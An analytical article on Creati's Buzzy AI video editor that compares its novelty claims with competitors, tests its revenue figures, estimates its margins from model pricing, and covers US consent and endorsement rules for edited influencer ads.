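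Kuaishou also claimed a first, calling Kling O1 the "industry's first unified multimodal creation tool". Such claims are common in product announcements, and almost any product can be called the first of its kind if its category is defined narrowly enough.

### Was it the first editor driven by chat?

Most of these products take a prompt, which can be a single instruction that the software discards once it has produced a clip. In a chat, the software retains the earlier exchanges, so the user can respond to the result with something like "keep the new jacket, but make it darker" without specifying which jacket they mean.

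Runway also launched a conversational interface for its image and video models, Chat Mode, on 12 June 2025, according to the company's changelog, Runway (2026). Aleph, its editing model, came out the following month. Runway's *Creating with Chat Mode*, a help page with screenshots from December 2025, explains that users can upload a video, edit it "through natural conversation" and describe what should stay and what should change in the next attempt. Each message includes the whole conversation, and after ten text-only messages in a row, the user has to spend credits to continue.

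This was the kind of chat-based editing Creati described, and it was available at least four months before Buzzy's launch. Chat Mode was open to all users, but Aleph required a paid plan.

Adobe was moving in the same direction. In March 2026, it called typing a prompt the first breakthrough and conversation the next, and said it was introducing AI assistants across its products (Adobe, 2026).

Seedance 2.0, another model that Buzzy's video generator used, was also available on Runway about three weeks before Creati's English-language release. Runway added it on 7 April 2026 for generating and editing video, initially for customers outside the United States on two of its plans.

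### Was it the first to keep everything else the same?

Other companies had promised to edit part of a video without changing the rest before Creati did. Meta said that Movie Gen "preserves the original content, targeting only the relevant pixels", which is clearer than anything in Creati's release. Movie Gen was a research model, so Meta's description doesn't establish that a working product existed. Luma made a similar promise for a product, saying customers could edit individual elements "without changing the entire shot".

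Luma's other statements use preservation to mean different things. In *Modify Video* (2025), Luma AI promised to keep the original motion and performance "perfectly intact". An actor could become a monster in a spaceship and still make the same gestures at the same moments. Users chose how far to depart from the source with three presets, Adhere, Flex and Reimagine. Even Adhere, the most cautious, was mainly for changing textures. In a December 2025 press release, Luma promised that its later model, Ray3 Modify, would make edits "without destabilizing continuity or identity". An edit could meet that description if a presenter still looked like the same person, even if every pixel of their face had changed.

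Kuaishou's wording is similarly vague. It said Kling O1 performs "pixel-level semantic reconstruction", which describes how finely the model redraws a picture but not which parts it leaves unchanged. Creati's phrase "precisely at the pixel level" also leaves this unclear.

Pika advertises Pikaswaps as a way to replace something "while keeping the scene". Sample requests on its developer page spell out what to keep. In one, the user replaces the view from a train window with an underwater scene but asks for the woman, the orange velvet seats and the wooden cabin to stay "exactly the same", which suggests the model doesn't reliably keep them unless the request mentions them. When Pikaswaps launched in February 2025, a commenter on hunted.space asked how Pika ensured accurate replacements in complex scenes, much as Buzzy's users did the following year.

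Runway was the most open about the difficulty. Its *Aleph Prompting Guide* suggests dealing with "unexpected changes to parts of the video you wanted to preserve" by adding a phrase such as "the background stays unchanged" to the request. This may help, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because the model still redraws the clip.

That limitation matters for Adobe too, because Firefly's Prompt to Edit ran on Runway's Aleph when it launched. Unless Adobe added a step to restore the original pixels, its customers were getting the same unexpected changes, even though fxguide said Firefly applied edits "directly to the clip" and ended the need to regenerate everything.

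Three weeks after Buzzy's release, Runway introduced Aleph 2.0, in which the user edits one frame and the model carries the change through the clip. Runway now promises "changing only what you ask for while preserving everything else" in its *Aleph 2.0 Prompting Guide*. Creati seems to have been trying to make the same promise in April, though Runway's guide doesn't include a measurement of preservation either.

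None of these statements proves that any of the products leaves the rest of a video exactly as it was, and the benchmarks suggest that leading models still make unintended changes. Ordinary masking and overlays can keep the untouched pixels exactly, but they aren't new. To be first in the strict sense, Buzzy would have had to combine exact preservation with convincing generative edits, and Creati hasn't shown that it does.

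### Changing the picture or arranging the shots

Some of the best-known AI editors do a different job from Buzzy, finding the useful parts of existing footage and putting them in order. TechNode Global describes one of them, ChatCut, as a tool for interviews and other unscripted speech. The user says what kind of video they want, and ChatCut assembles a draft in minutes.

ChatCut and Buzzy make different kinds of mistakes. ChatCut can cut footage without redrawing a speaker's face, but it could choose the wrong answer from an interview or cut a sentence in a way that changes its meaning. Buzzy can distort a presenter's hand even when it leaves every shot in place. A business that films a twenty-minute interview will probably need a tool like ChatCut. If the speaker is holding last year's product, the business will need a tool like Buzzy to replace it.

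Adobe's Quick Cut turns raw footage into a structured first draft, and its Prompt to Edit alters the picture. ByteDance owns Seedance, which can alter footage, and CapCut, a widely used timeline editor.

In April Buzzy could alter and generate footage, but in June Filmora found that it had no timeline. The July relaunch added features but didn't really make Buzzy a tool for arranging clips. The investor's page *Creati AI* describes a single workflow for finding ideas, generating video, editing it and trying again. NeuronFeed's *Buzzy launches agentic video creation platform with infinite canvas* adds automated moodboards, collections of images that set a project's style. Users could now build a longer film, but at least one still wanted a timeline.

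Runway moved sooner towards arranging footage. It added tools to trim, join and reorder clips on 18 June, and on 9 July, about two weeks before Buzzy's relaunch, it put a timeline inside its conversational Agent. An advertiser could then generate a clip, alter it and cut it into a finished video in one conversation.

Creati's July claim to have "the first truly agentic infinite canvas" is harder to dismiss than its April claims. Runway launched Workflows, a workspace where users connect models and editing steps as nodes, in October 2025. But it didn't announce that its agent could build and run these workflows until 23 July 2026, the day after Buzzy's relaunch. If a workflow counts as a canvas, Creati was a day ahead of Runway. However, other companies also have canvases, and "truly" is vague enough that Creati can choose which ones count.

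### An investor's case for editing agents

Justine Moore of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made an optimistic case for this market in *It's time for agentic video editing* (2026), three months before Buzzy's launch. She starts from a rule of thumb that editing takes 80% of the time and energy in video production, and filming or generating takes the other 20%. An agent that could do much of the editing would therefore save more work than a better camera or video generator.

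Moore argues that three developments have made such agents possible. Models can now process long videos, up to an hour in Gemini 3's case, and can use other software. Generated footage has also become good enough to mix with filmed material.

She expects agents to sort footage, coordinate other models, polish details, adapt videos for different platforms and eventually improve the storytelling. Her examples of existing products include Eddie AI, which compares takes and organises footage from several cameras, and Underlord, an agent from the editing company Descript. Both were available before Buzzy launched in April, which is further evidence that editing by conversation was not new.

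Moore's argument supports the arranging tools better than it supports Buzzy's original pitch. She wants agents to polish uneven lighting between clips, background noise and filler words such as "um". An agent can fix many of these with ordinary editing tools, without using a generative model to redraw anyone. Buzzy's July canvas fits her argument better, since coordinating several models is one of the jobs she lists.

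Moore also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Luma AI brings character consistency to video with Ray3* (Gülen, 2025) describes Luma as backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and Moore ends her essay by inviting founders building video agents to contact her. Her essay is good evidence of what investors were looking for in January 2026, but much weaker evidence for her prediction that agents will "dramatically increase the quality of all video" within months or years.

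### How large is a $20 million round?

Creati's $20 million round was far larger than those of some young companies in this market. ChatCut raised $1.35 million in its first round, from the Chinese investor ZhenFund and Singapore's Antler. Mito AI, which makes a shared workspace for film-makers and brands, raised $4.5 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mito AI raises $4.5M to empower video professionals with AI tools* (2026). Both companies were probably at an earlier stage than Creati.

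The sum was hardly unusual, though. Axios' *Startup raises $20 million to bring toys to life* (2026) reported that Nauk Nauk also raised $20 million in June 2026, for an app that turns photos of toys into animated videos of 15 to 20 seconds.

The companies at the top of the market are much larger. Runway has raised $860 million in total and is valued at $5.3 billion, according to myainews.pages.dev, a small AI news site. Its reported funding is about thirty times Creati's known total of at least $28 million. Even if the site overstated Runway's funding by a factor of two, the gap would still be large.

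Higgsfield is the more worrying comparison for Creati because it also depends on other companies' models. Intel Capital's *Our Investment in Higgsfield AI* argues that this is an advantage, because choosing and combining models becomes valuable when many good ones have different strengths, and Higgsfield doesn't have to guess which one will win. Zhang could make the same argument for Buzzy's agent.

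But Higgsfield has got much further with it. Intel Capital says its annualised revenue grew from roughly $20 million to more than $700 million in a year. TrustList's *Higgsfield adds TCV and NVIDIA to its Series B for AI video* later gave a figure of $1 billion, reached 18 months after launch. At that rate, Higgsfield takes in as much in about a week as Creati raised in its 2026 round. These figures come from the company and one of its investors. They measure sales, not profit, and Higgsfield, like Creati, has to pay for the models it uses.

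| Company | What its tools do | Base model | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Alter, generate and arrange footage | Its own, plus other companies' | $860 million in total |
| Luma AI | Alter and generate footage | Its own | Venture capital, including from Andreessen Horowitz |
| Higgsfield | Make videos and images for brands | Many companies' models | Series B led by DST in August; TCV and NVIDIA joined later |
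| ByteDance | Alter footage with Seedance, arrange it with CapCut | Its own | Large technology company |
| Kuaishou | Alter and generate footage with Kling | Its own | Listed company |
| Adobe | Alter and arrange footage | Partners' models for typed video edits | Listed company |
| Buzzy | Alter and generate footage | Other companies' models | $20 million in 2026 |
| Mito AI | Help teams make videos with AI models | Existing models | $4.5 million |
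| ChatCut | Arrange spoken footage | None needed for cutting | $1.35 million |

A company can compete without owning a base model. Adobe's *Edit videos using text prompts* shows customers how to choose between Kling 3.0 Omni and Runway Aleph when they edit a clip. Adobe added the Kling 3.0 models in April 2026, two weeks before Buzzy's release, and by then Firefly offered more than 30 models, according to Adobe (2026). Runway trains its own models but also sells access to Seedance, Kling and others. A choice of models was therefore already normal for such services when Creati advertised it prominently in July.

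Runway's customers can also get part of the guarantee missing from Creati's release by doing some of the work themselves. In July 2026 Runway added a tool that cuts out a person or object the user describes and gives it a transparent background, and in August it added tools for blending videos. A user could, for example, alter the background of a clip and then put the original presenter back on top. This would preserve the presenter much better than a redraw, as long as the altered clip kept the same timing and camera position. It takes more skill than typing one sentence, so an editor that did it automatically would still offer something useful.

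### What was different about Buzzy?

Creati may have been the first to sell an "AI Video Photoshop" under that name, but Runway already offered video editing by chat. Others had also promised that edits would leave the rest of the video unchanged, and there is no evidence that Creati was the first to achieve this.

Creati's list of edits for Buzzy included a few less common ones, such as correcting a presenter's eye contact and changing a spoken line. Neither appears in Runway's guide to Aleph or Kuaishou's announcement of Kling O1, but that doesn't mean Buzzy was the first to offer either. Seedance 2.0, for example, could already alter the sound in an existing video.

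Buzzy may also have accepted longer clips than some earlier editors. Aleph used the first 5 seconds of a video by default, according to a Runway help page, and Luma's Modify Video was limited to 10 seconds at launch. The user who complained about Buzzy in July reported a limit of 14 seconds. If Buzzy had the same limit in April, it could edit a slightly longer advertisement in one piece, though the longer limit probably came from the model it was renting.

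Replacing a product was a better selling point. Runway warned in its first Aleph guide that objects taken from a reference image "may not be consistent at this time". That is a serious problem for a shop owner who needs to show the right bottle with the right label. Creati centred its pitch on this task and had experience placing real products in generated videos. If Buzzy did it more reliably than Aleph, small businesses had a good reason to choose it. But Creati didn't publish a comparison, and Kuaishou was already advertising Kling O1 for product videos made from uploaded images.

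Creati has a stronger case for having been early in automating the marketing work that surrounds video editing. Runway Ads, launched in October 2026, examines a customer's best-performing ads on Meta, Google and TikTok, generates new versions and publishes those the customer approves. Creati had announced much the same idea ten months earlier as its "AI Viral Machine", but by April 2026 it had turned to repairing clips, where it had more established competitors.

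## Do the revenue figures hold up, and can the business make money?

Creati's published revenue figures all come from the company and cover its older products, not Buzzy. Outside estimates are far lower, but none clearly covers the whole business. Buzzy's finances are easier to assess through its costs, because the video models Creati rents have public list prices. Customers pay for the results with credits that cost about one cent each.

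### What Creati has claimed

| Date | Users | Revenue | Where the figures appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 10 million downloads | $10 million, annualised | AIM Research |
| July 2025 | Not given | $13 million | News Channel Nebraska |
| April 2026 | Over 20 million users | $15 million ARR | Buzzy |

Other accounts of the April launch give 25 million users, and in one interview the company's ARR had "once reached" $20 million.

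ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is current subscription revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes $1.25 million from subscribers in one month can report an ARR of $15 million, even if it earned far less in earlier months. The July 2025 headline mentions only "$13 Million in Revenue", which could mean ARR or money Creati had already earned.

The dates are hard to fit together. Creati says in the April release that Creati Studio, its main product before Buzzy, reached $15 million "within its first year". The Creati iPhone app came out in March 2024, so its first year ended around when AIM Research reported $10 million. Creati claimed only $13 million that July. All three figures can be right if Creati Studio's first year began later than the app's, perhaps with a web version, but Creati doesn't give a starting date.

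It is also unclear what Creati was earning when it launched Buzzy. "Reached" and "once reached" both describe a high point, so either could be true even if sales had since halved.

Even if the figures are accurate, growth was fairly slow for this market. Revenue rose by half in about a year while the number of users doubled, so revenue per user fell from $1 to 75 cents. Sacra estimates that OpenArt, which also sells AI images and video to hobbyists and small businesses, increased its revenue from $20 million to $100 million between June 2025 and June 2026.

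Some of Creati's claims about its customers are hard to believe as stated. AIM Research reports that some customers saw conversion rates rise from 5% to 50%, which would mean half of all viewers bought something or signed up. According to the News Channel Nebraska article, a company called Street Vogue went from bankruptcy to profit, and its revenue grew to twelve times what it had been, after six months with Creati. The article also says that Street Vogue moved its budget for shooting content into advertising, which could explain much of the growth.

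### What outsiders estimate

The highest outside revenue figure, about $450,000 a month or $5.4 million a year, comes from Screensdesign's *Creati's $450K/Month AI Photo Empire*, a study of how the Creati app wins subscribers. The study also reports more than 950,000 installs, but it gives this as a monthly figure in one place and as the total since launch in another. It seems to date from 2025, because it mentions an update from April of that year, but it also calls that date "futuristic", so nobody can have checked the text very carefully.

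AppGoblin, which builds its estimates partly on App Store data, puts the iPhone app's revenue in spring 2026 much lower, at under $10,000 a month. It also estimates that the app had 1.2 million total installs and 70,500 monthly users, and that new installs had fallen to about 9,700 a month.

These two estimates could both be right. If the app had 950,000 installs by spring 2025 and 1.2 million a year later, it gained about 21,000 a month on average, and the latest rate is less than half of that. Screensdesign says advertising heavily supported the app's growth, while Creati says influencers promoted it at very low cost. Screensdesign's account fits the later decline better, because an app that grows through advertising can shrink quickly when the advertising stops.

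GetLatka's *How Creati AI CEO Ella Zhang grew Creati AI to $550K revenue* puts the whole company's 2025 revenue at $550,000. It also lists five employees, no outside funding and a valuation of $1.7 million. The funding entry is false, since the company raised $8 million in 2022, and the valuation makes little sense for a business that sold shares for $20 million a few months later. GetLatka also mixes figures from companies with its own estimates and doesn't specify which kind the $550,000 is, so that figure deserves very little weight.

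### What could reconcile the figures?

The spring 2025 claim has some outside support. If Screensdesign's estimate is roughly right, the app brought in about half of the $10 million, and sales on the web and Android could have made up the rest.

The April 2026 claim of $15 million in ARR has much less support. AppGoblin's estimate is under $120,000 a year, less than 1% of the claimed figure. If the claim is true, nearly all of the revenue came from sources AppGoblin doesn't track. Businesses often subscribe on a company's website, where Apple takes no commission, and Creati names the fashion retailers Shein and Cider as early adopters. A few large contracts could bring in more revenue than the iPhone app.

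The download figure needs a similar explanation. Creati claimed 10 million downloads when the iPhone app had roughly a million, so about nine in ten must have come from Android or other apps, or been counted under a looser definition of a download. Creati might also be counting people who signed up for ZMO.ai, which had 7 million monthly users, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Averages at least show whether the claim is possible. Dividing $15 million by 20 million users gives 75 cents each, but most people who try an app like this never pay. The number of paying customers depends on what they bought:

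| Price | Payers needed for $15 million a year | Share of 20 million users |
|---|---|---|
| $29.52 a year, the yearly plan Screensdesign found | 508,000 | 2.5% |
| $39.99 a year | 375,000 | 1.9% |
| $9.99 a month | 125,000 | 0.6% |

Shares of users who pay can believably be this size. Sacra's *Emergent* reports that an AI app builder has about 150,000 paying customers among more than 6 million users, or roughly 2.5%. But 375,000 paying customers would be five times the number of people who used Creati's iPhone app in a month.

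Another possibility is that Creati multiplied an unusually good month by twelve. This can greatly overstate revenue when customers pay for a year in advance. If a company sells 10,000 yearly plans at $29.52 each in one month, those subscriptions are worth about $295,000 a year, but multiplying the month's takings by twelve gives $3.5 million. Nothing shows that Creati did this, but it sold yearly plans and hasn't explained how it calculates ARR.

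Influencers on Creati's marketplace earn money when businesses use their templates. If Creati counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the influencers' share, its revenue looks larger than the amount it keeps.

Redpoint's investment is modest evidence in Creati's favour. Investors normally examine a company's accounts before putting in millions of dollars, so Redpoint probably found real sales. But it may have invested because of the new product or the founder, and it hasn't publicly endorsed the $15 million figure. Most likely, Creati's annualised revenue peaked at several million dollars in 2025, possibly more than $10 million, and its phone app then declined sharply.

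The Alibaba fund's page, *Creati AI*, describes the business as "Creati AI (now 'Buzzy')", which may mean that Buzzy is replacing the old products. If so, Buzzy matters more to Creati than a second product usually would, and the company needs it to earn money fairly soon.

### What Buzzy charges, and what it probably pays

Filmora listed four monthly plans in June 2026:

| Plan | Price | Credits | Price per credit | Videos at once |
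|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $19 | 2,000 | 0.95 cents | 2 |
| Pro | $39 | 4,000 | 0.98 cents | 4 |
| Ultra | $99 | 10,000 | 0.99 cents | 6 |
| Infinite | $199 | 20,000 | 1.00 cents | 8 |

Each credit costs slightly more on Buzzy's larger plans, although larger plans usually offer a discount. Customers who upgrade are paying to run more jobs at once and, from the Pro plan upwards, to upload faces.

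The number of credits an edit uses doesn't seem to be public. But those credits must bring in at least what Buzzy pays its supplier for the edit, or Buzzy loses money on it.

ByteDance charges for Seedance by the token, a unit of processed video. The formula appears in Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*:

tokens = (input seconds + output seconds) × width × height × frames per second / 1,024

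The formula gives 21,600 tokens per second of video at 1,280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026), a 15-second generated clip uses 308,880 tokens, or 20,592 a second, which is close enough to confirm the formula. TechNode gives list prices of $6.40 per million tokens for generating a video from scratch and $3.90 for editing one.

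Editing a ten-second clip costs $1.61, about 22% more than the $1.32 for generating a new one, because ByteDance bills for both the original video and the result. The model therefore processes 20 seconds of video, or 411,840 tokens, for each ten-second edit.

Creati's argument for repairing clips still holds. At these prices, repair is cheaper if an edit is more than 1.22 times as likely to succeed as a new generation. If 5% of generated clips are usable, as Zhang's figure has it, edits would need to succeed more than about 6% of the time, rather than the 5% needed if both cost the same.

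Elsewhere, the same kind of edit costs from a few cents to several dollars. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing* lists ByteDance's rate for editing with the newer model as $6.40 per million tokens. WaveSpeedAI's *Seedance 2.0 Video Edit API* costs 15 cents a second, counting both the input and the output. Picsart's *Seedance 2.0 Mini Video Edit* uses a smaller model and costs about a cent a second, though it is unclear whether Picsart also bills for the input.

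| Ten-second edit at 720p | Cost | Basic credits needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Mini, from Picsart | $0.10 to $0.20 | 11 to 21 |
| Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's list price | $1.61 | 169 |
| Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's list price | $2.76 | 291 |
| Seedance 2.0, from WaveSpeedAI | $3.00 | 316 |

The same edit costs more at 1080p, the highest resolution Filmora found on Buzzy. WaveSpeedAI charges $7.50 for it. At that price, the Basic plan would pay for only two edits a month, with nothing left for Creati.

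Creati may pay less than any of these prices. BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud business, also sells Seedance 2.0 through private contracts with an agreed price and volume, according to AWS Marketplace's *Dreamina Seedance 2.0*. A startup that commits to a large volume should get a discount, but it risks buying more video than its customers want.

Buzzy's free trial gave new users 50 credits, worth about 48 cents on the Basic plan. Editing even a four-second clip with Seedance 2.0 would cost Creati 64 cents at list price. If those credits cover an edit, Creati is using a cheaper model, paying less than list price or accepting a loss to win customers.

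### How much would Creati keep?

A margin is the share of a sale that remains after the seller has paid for what it sold. The estimates below depend on these assumptions:

- The customer edits a ten-second clip at 720p and gets back ten seconds.
- Buzzy uses Seedance 2.0 and pays ByteDance's March 2026 list price in China, at TechNode's exchange rate.
- The customer has the $19 plan and uses every credit.
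- An edit costs 200, 300 or 400 credits. These numbers are guesses.
- An edit succeeds 57% of the time, the completion rate of a strong model in CoVEBench, and attempts are independent.
- The model is the only cost. Salaries, advertising, storage, card fees and Buzzy's own agent are free.

| Credits per attempt | Customer pays | Margin if Creati charges for every attempt | Margin if failed edits are free |
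|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1.90 | 15% | −48% |
| 300 | $2.85 | 44% | 1% |
| 400 | $3.80 | 58% | 26% |

The last two columns differ because of retries. At a 57% success rate, Creati pays for about 1.75 attempts per good edit, which raises its cost from $1.61 to $2.82. ByteDance won't cover the cost of the extra attempts. CometAPI reports that BytePlus charges only for successfully generated videos, but those include clips that show the wrong bottle.

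Creati can protect its margin by charging for every attempt, as most such services do, but then the customer pays for the failed ones. At 300 credits an attempt, a good edit costs $5 on average, and the $19 plan covers about four. That is very little compared with an influencer's fee, but expensive for someone who makes videos for fun.

Subscribers who don't use all their credits are much more profitable. Someone on the Basic plan who makes three attempts in a month costs Creati $4.82, which leaves a margin of 75%. These subscribers could be Buzzy's largest source of profit if it works like other subscriptions, but people who rarely use a tool are also likely to cancel it.

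Discounts, however, reduce what Creati earns per credit. Zhang wrote in the Product Hunt post for July's relaunch, which hunted.space reproduces, that yearly subscriptions were already 60% off. If that discount applied to the June price with the same number of credits, a year of Basic would cost $7.60 a month, and a credit would bring in 0.38 cents. Creati would lose money on a 300-credit edit and need to charge 423 credits to break even. At 300 credits per edit, the plan could make money only from customers who used less than about 71% of their allowance.

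Creati would need about 66,000 subscribers on Buzzy's full-price Basic plan, or 32,000 on Pro, to bring in $15 million a year. It would need hundreds of thousands on the old app's cheaper yearly plans. With the 44% margin from the table, $15 million in revenue would leave $6.5 million for salaries, marketing and everything else. That could be enough for a small company, but might not be for one that depends on heavy advertising.

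Cheaper models could improve the margin more than a higher price would. If Seedance 2.0 Mini can change the colour of a mug well enough, Creati could charge 100 credits for the job and keep 79% to 89% of the money. An agent that uses the cheap model whenever it is good enough is therefore worth a lot to Creati, as long as its mistakes don't lead to extra retries.

### Zhang's case for the steps before and after generation

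Around the April launch, Zhang argued that the companies behind base models will solve video generation themselves, so applications should help users find an idea beforehand and fix the result afterwards. Zhang also thinks agents should eventually earn a commission on results instead of charging subscriptions.

The first half of the argument is sound. A company with $20 million can't expect to beat ByteDance or Google at training models. Even OpenAI gave up its consumer video app, Sora, seven months after launch. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (Rowand and Vickery, 2026) cites reports that Sora cost $15 million a day to run and earned just $1.4 million in total from app sales. Rowand and Vickery blame the choice of customer as much as the cost of computing, because consumers try AI video a few times and move on, while businesses already spend heavily on video and can measure what they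 save.

This supports Zhang's decision to aim Buzzy at small businesses and marketing teams. The idea that editing is outside the model makers' reach because it comes after generation is weaker. Editing uses much the same technology, and a company that improves its generator can usually improve its editor too. Google added editing by text prompt to Google Vids in July 2026 (Luk, *Introducing Gemini Omni Flash in Google Vids*, 2026). The announcement addresses marketers and business owners launching products, the customers Creati wants.

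If base models do solve generation, Buzzy will depend more on filmed footage and on the search for ideas. Ideas are further from what model makers do, and Creati has worked on them for longer. But the protection it used to claim there came from training on customers' advertising results. In 2025, according to the News Channel Nebraska article, Creati uploaded customers' advertisements to Ads Manager, collected the click-through rates and used them to train its idea-generating model. A customer who left would supposedly have to spend $5,000 to $6,000 rerunning advertisements or lose at least 20% of their clicks.

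The number comes from promotional text, but the reasoning makes sense because a new supplier wouldn't have the advertising results. The April release doesn't mention this feature. A customer who uses Buzzy only to replace a bottle in a video can download the file and use another editor next time.

### A supplier that sells to the same customers

ByteDance supplies Seedance and competes with Buzzy for Seedance's users. It has put Seedance 2.0 into its own editor, CapCut, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes, and also sells access to the model on its Dreamina website. Dreamina's *Seedance Price* lists 1,575 credits for $15 a month. A second of 720p video costs 17 credits with Seedance 2.0 and 37 with Seedance 2.5.

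| Price per generated second at 720p | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's list price for developers | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| Dreamina, monthly plan | $0.16 | $0.35 |
| Dreamina, yearly plan in its first year ($100.79) | $0.09 | $0.20 |
| Dreamina, first month from October 2026 ($0.29) | $0.003 | $0.007 |

The Dreamina prices apply only if the customer uses every credit. In that case, a new yearly subscriber pays ByteDance less per second of video than Creati would pay at list price. Creati can't match that price on generation alone unless it has a large discount or is willing to lose money.

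Kuaishou, which supplies Kling, can do the same. Rowand and Vickery point out that it can subsidise the running costs of its video model from the rest of its business, which has a gross margin of 55%. They contrast this with Runway and Pika, which have to cover such costs from what they sell. Creati is in the same weaker position as Runway and Pika.

Suppliers also control who gets a model and when. In March 2026, ByteDance was restricting Seedance 2.0 to its own staff and invited business clients, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). In late August, CometAPI still described broad access to Seedance 2.5 as unconfirmed, seven weeks after Buzzy had announced it. Creati evidently got access, but it can't count on getting each new model early.

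Limits on content could hurt Buzzy more. CapCut blocks input images that contain real faces. If ByteDance applied the same rule to every company that rents Seedance, Buzzy couldn't use the model for an influencer's video, which is Creati's main example of what a business would pay for.

### Why did Buzzy move into generation?

Three months after Zhang argued for leaving generation to others, Creati promoted Buzzy as a way to generate 20-minute films. It also built a site around ByteDance's newest model and put the model's name in the web address. In Buzzy's announcement of the site, Zhang talked about sharper outputs, longer clips and better continuity, all of which depend largely on ByteDance.

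Someone who has just heard of Seedance 2.5 will search for it by name, so the web address could bring in customers cheaply. Offering generation also suits creators, who prefer to generate and repair a clip in one place. But people who came for Seedance can easily leave for Dreamina, and Creati has the least control over its costs in generation.

Generating a 20-minute film once costs about $158 with Seedance 2.0 at list price and $277 with Seedance 2.5. Creati's most expensive plan in June brought in $199 a month, so a single film made with the newer model would cost more than that, even if every shot worked the first time. Dreamina's budgeting example allows five attempts for each finished clip, which would raise the cost to about $790 or $1,390. Creati would have to sell customers who make long films far more credits than any of its June plans included.

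### The case for a company in the middle

The best reply to these worries is that relying on several suppliers is safer than relying on one. Rowand and Vickery, of the investment firm Activant, expect lasting value to collect in the layer that coordinates models. They argue that video models are becoming less alike because people want more variety in video than in fluent English. They also quote an estimate that, in mid-2025, a video model's place in the top five had a half-life of about 30 days. Buzzy can switch models as the rankings change.

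Being able to switch models also limits what any supplier can charge. CometAPI lists 720p generation at 10 cents a second with Wan 3.0 and 12 cents with Vidu Q3, about half the price of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. If ByteDance raised its prices or withdrew access, Buzzy would lose some quality but could keep operating.

Other companies have built successful businesses on rented models. OpenArt had 8 million monthly users and 20 employees in January 2026 and reported a profit, according to Sacra. Asplund (2026) estimated in *Higgsfield at $230M ARR* that Higgsfield's ARR had reached $230 million by then, although revenue doesn't establish a profit.

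The same examples make it harder to see why a customer would choose Buzzy. Any competitor can rent Seedance, Kling and Wan, and several already do. A commenter on Product Hunt asked Zhang whether Buzzy's long-term moat would be its generation technology or the personalised workflow around it. The technology can't be the moat while ByteDance and Kuaishou own it, but the workflow could be if Creati learns from thousands of product replacements which model handles glass bottles and which one ruins hands. That knowledge would raise the success rate, reduce paid retries and be difficult for a newcomer to copy. Creati hasn't yet published evidence that it has this advantage.

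### Could an agent live on commission?

If Creati charged a commission on sales, its revenue would no longer be tied to the price of a second of video. Suppose Buzzy makes ten versions of a ten-second advertisement, at a model cost of about $28 including retries. With a 5% commission, Creati would recover that cost once the campaign had sold $560 worth of goods. If only one campaign in ten sold anything, that one would need to sell $5,600 worth to cover the cost of all ten. Those are modest sums for a shop that advertises regularly, and a single hit could earn Creati more than a year of subscriptions.

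If Creati charged commission, it would have to pay the supplier at once and wait for its share of sales. Commission would also attract the wrong customers, because a shop with a product nobody wants would prefer it, while a shop with a bestseller would choose the $19 plan.

Working out which sales Buzzy caused would be even harder. The price, the product and the advertising budget all affect sales, and the clicks Creati collected in 2025 aren't purchases. In Creati's main example, the influencer's video had already generated strong sales before anyone edited it. Buzzy saved the owner the cost of a reshoot but didn't supply the idea or the performance. Commission makes much more sense for an agent that finds a winning idea than for one that repairs a clip, and a shop owner who only wants one bottle replaced will probably prefer to pay $5.

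## What rules apply when an edit changes a person's words or the product they hold?

Suppose the shop owner in Creati's influencer example uses Buzzy to replace product A with product B and reword the script. Buzzy's release mentions the cost of a reshoot but not whether the influencer has agreed to either edit.

In the United States, the lack of agreement could be the owner's biggest legal problem, and labeling the video "AI-edited" wouldn't solve it. European and Chinese rules on AI-generated content also require disclosure to viewers, and some of those duties fall on Creati.

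### Did the influencer agree to this?

The owner needs permission to alter the footage and permission to use the person in it.

Under US copyright law, an influencer who films a video normally owns the copyright, even if someone else paid for it. Whoever paid gets the copyright only through a signed written transfer or a signed agreement that makes the video a "work made for hire". Without either, they have a licence to use the video on the terms they agreed with the influencer. An altered version is usually a derivative work, which also needs the copyright holder's permission. A licence to post the video for a year doesn't clearly include permission to change it.

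State law governs permission to use a person's likeness. New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name, picture or voice in advertising. A person who did not consent can ask a court to stop the advertisement and award damages. California's likeness statute sets damages of at least $750, and the person can also claim the profits from the unauthorised use. Neither state has a general exemption for small edits, because both laws depend on whether the person agreed to the use.

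An influencer's consent to one advertisement doesn't automatically extend to the next. If an edit replaces a shampoo with this year's version, the ad's owner has a reasonable case for the change when the contract covers "the brand's haircare range", but a weak one when it names only the original product. Changing the influencer's words is riskier still, since they may have agreed to the original script because it avoided a claim they didn't believe.

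Even a broad contract may not permit these edits. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, a clause allowing a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness is unenforceable if the replica replaces work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. New York has a similar law. Creati's selling point is that the influencer doesn't have to come back for a second shoot, so the first condition is easy to meet. A cloned voice speaking new lines probably counts as a replica, but swapping the bottle an influencer holds might not, since the influencer gave the rest of the performance.

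The owner's best protection is a contract with the influencer that names the products and the kinds of edits allowed, sets an end date and lets the influencer approve the finished version. Influencers will probably want to be paid for agreeing to the edits, so the owner may save less than Creati's example suggests.

### Is it a false endorsement?

An advertisement can be false even if the owner and the influencer consented to it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, says in its Endorsement Guides that advertisers may paraphrase an endorser but may not distort the person's opinion or experience. If an advertisement presents the endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must really have been using it when they gave the endorsement.

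Replacing the product can create a false endorsement even if the owner leaves the script alone. Suppose the influencer said of product A, "I've used this every day for a month." After the edit, the same sentence refers to product B, which the influencer may never have touched, and the claim is now false. By comparison, rewording the script can be harmless if it keeps the meaning and the influencer stands by it.

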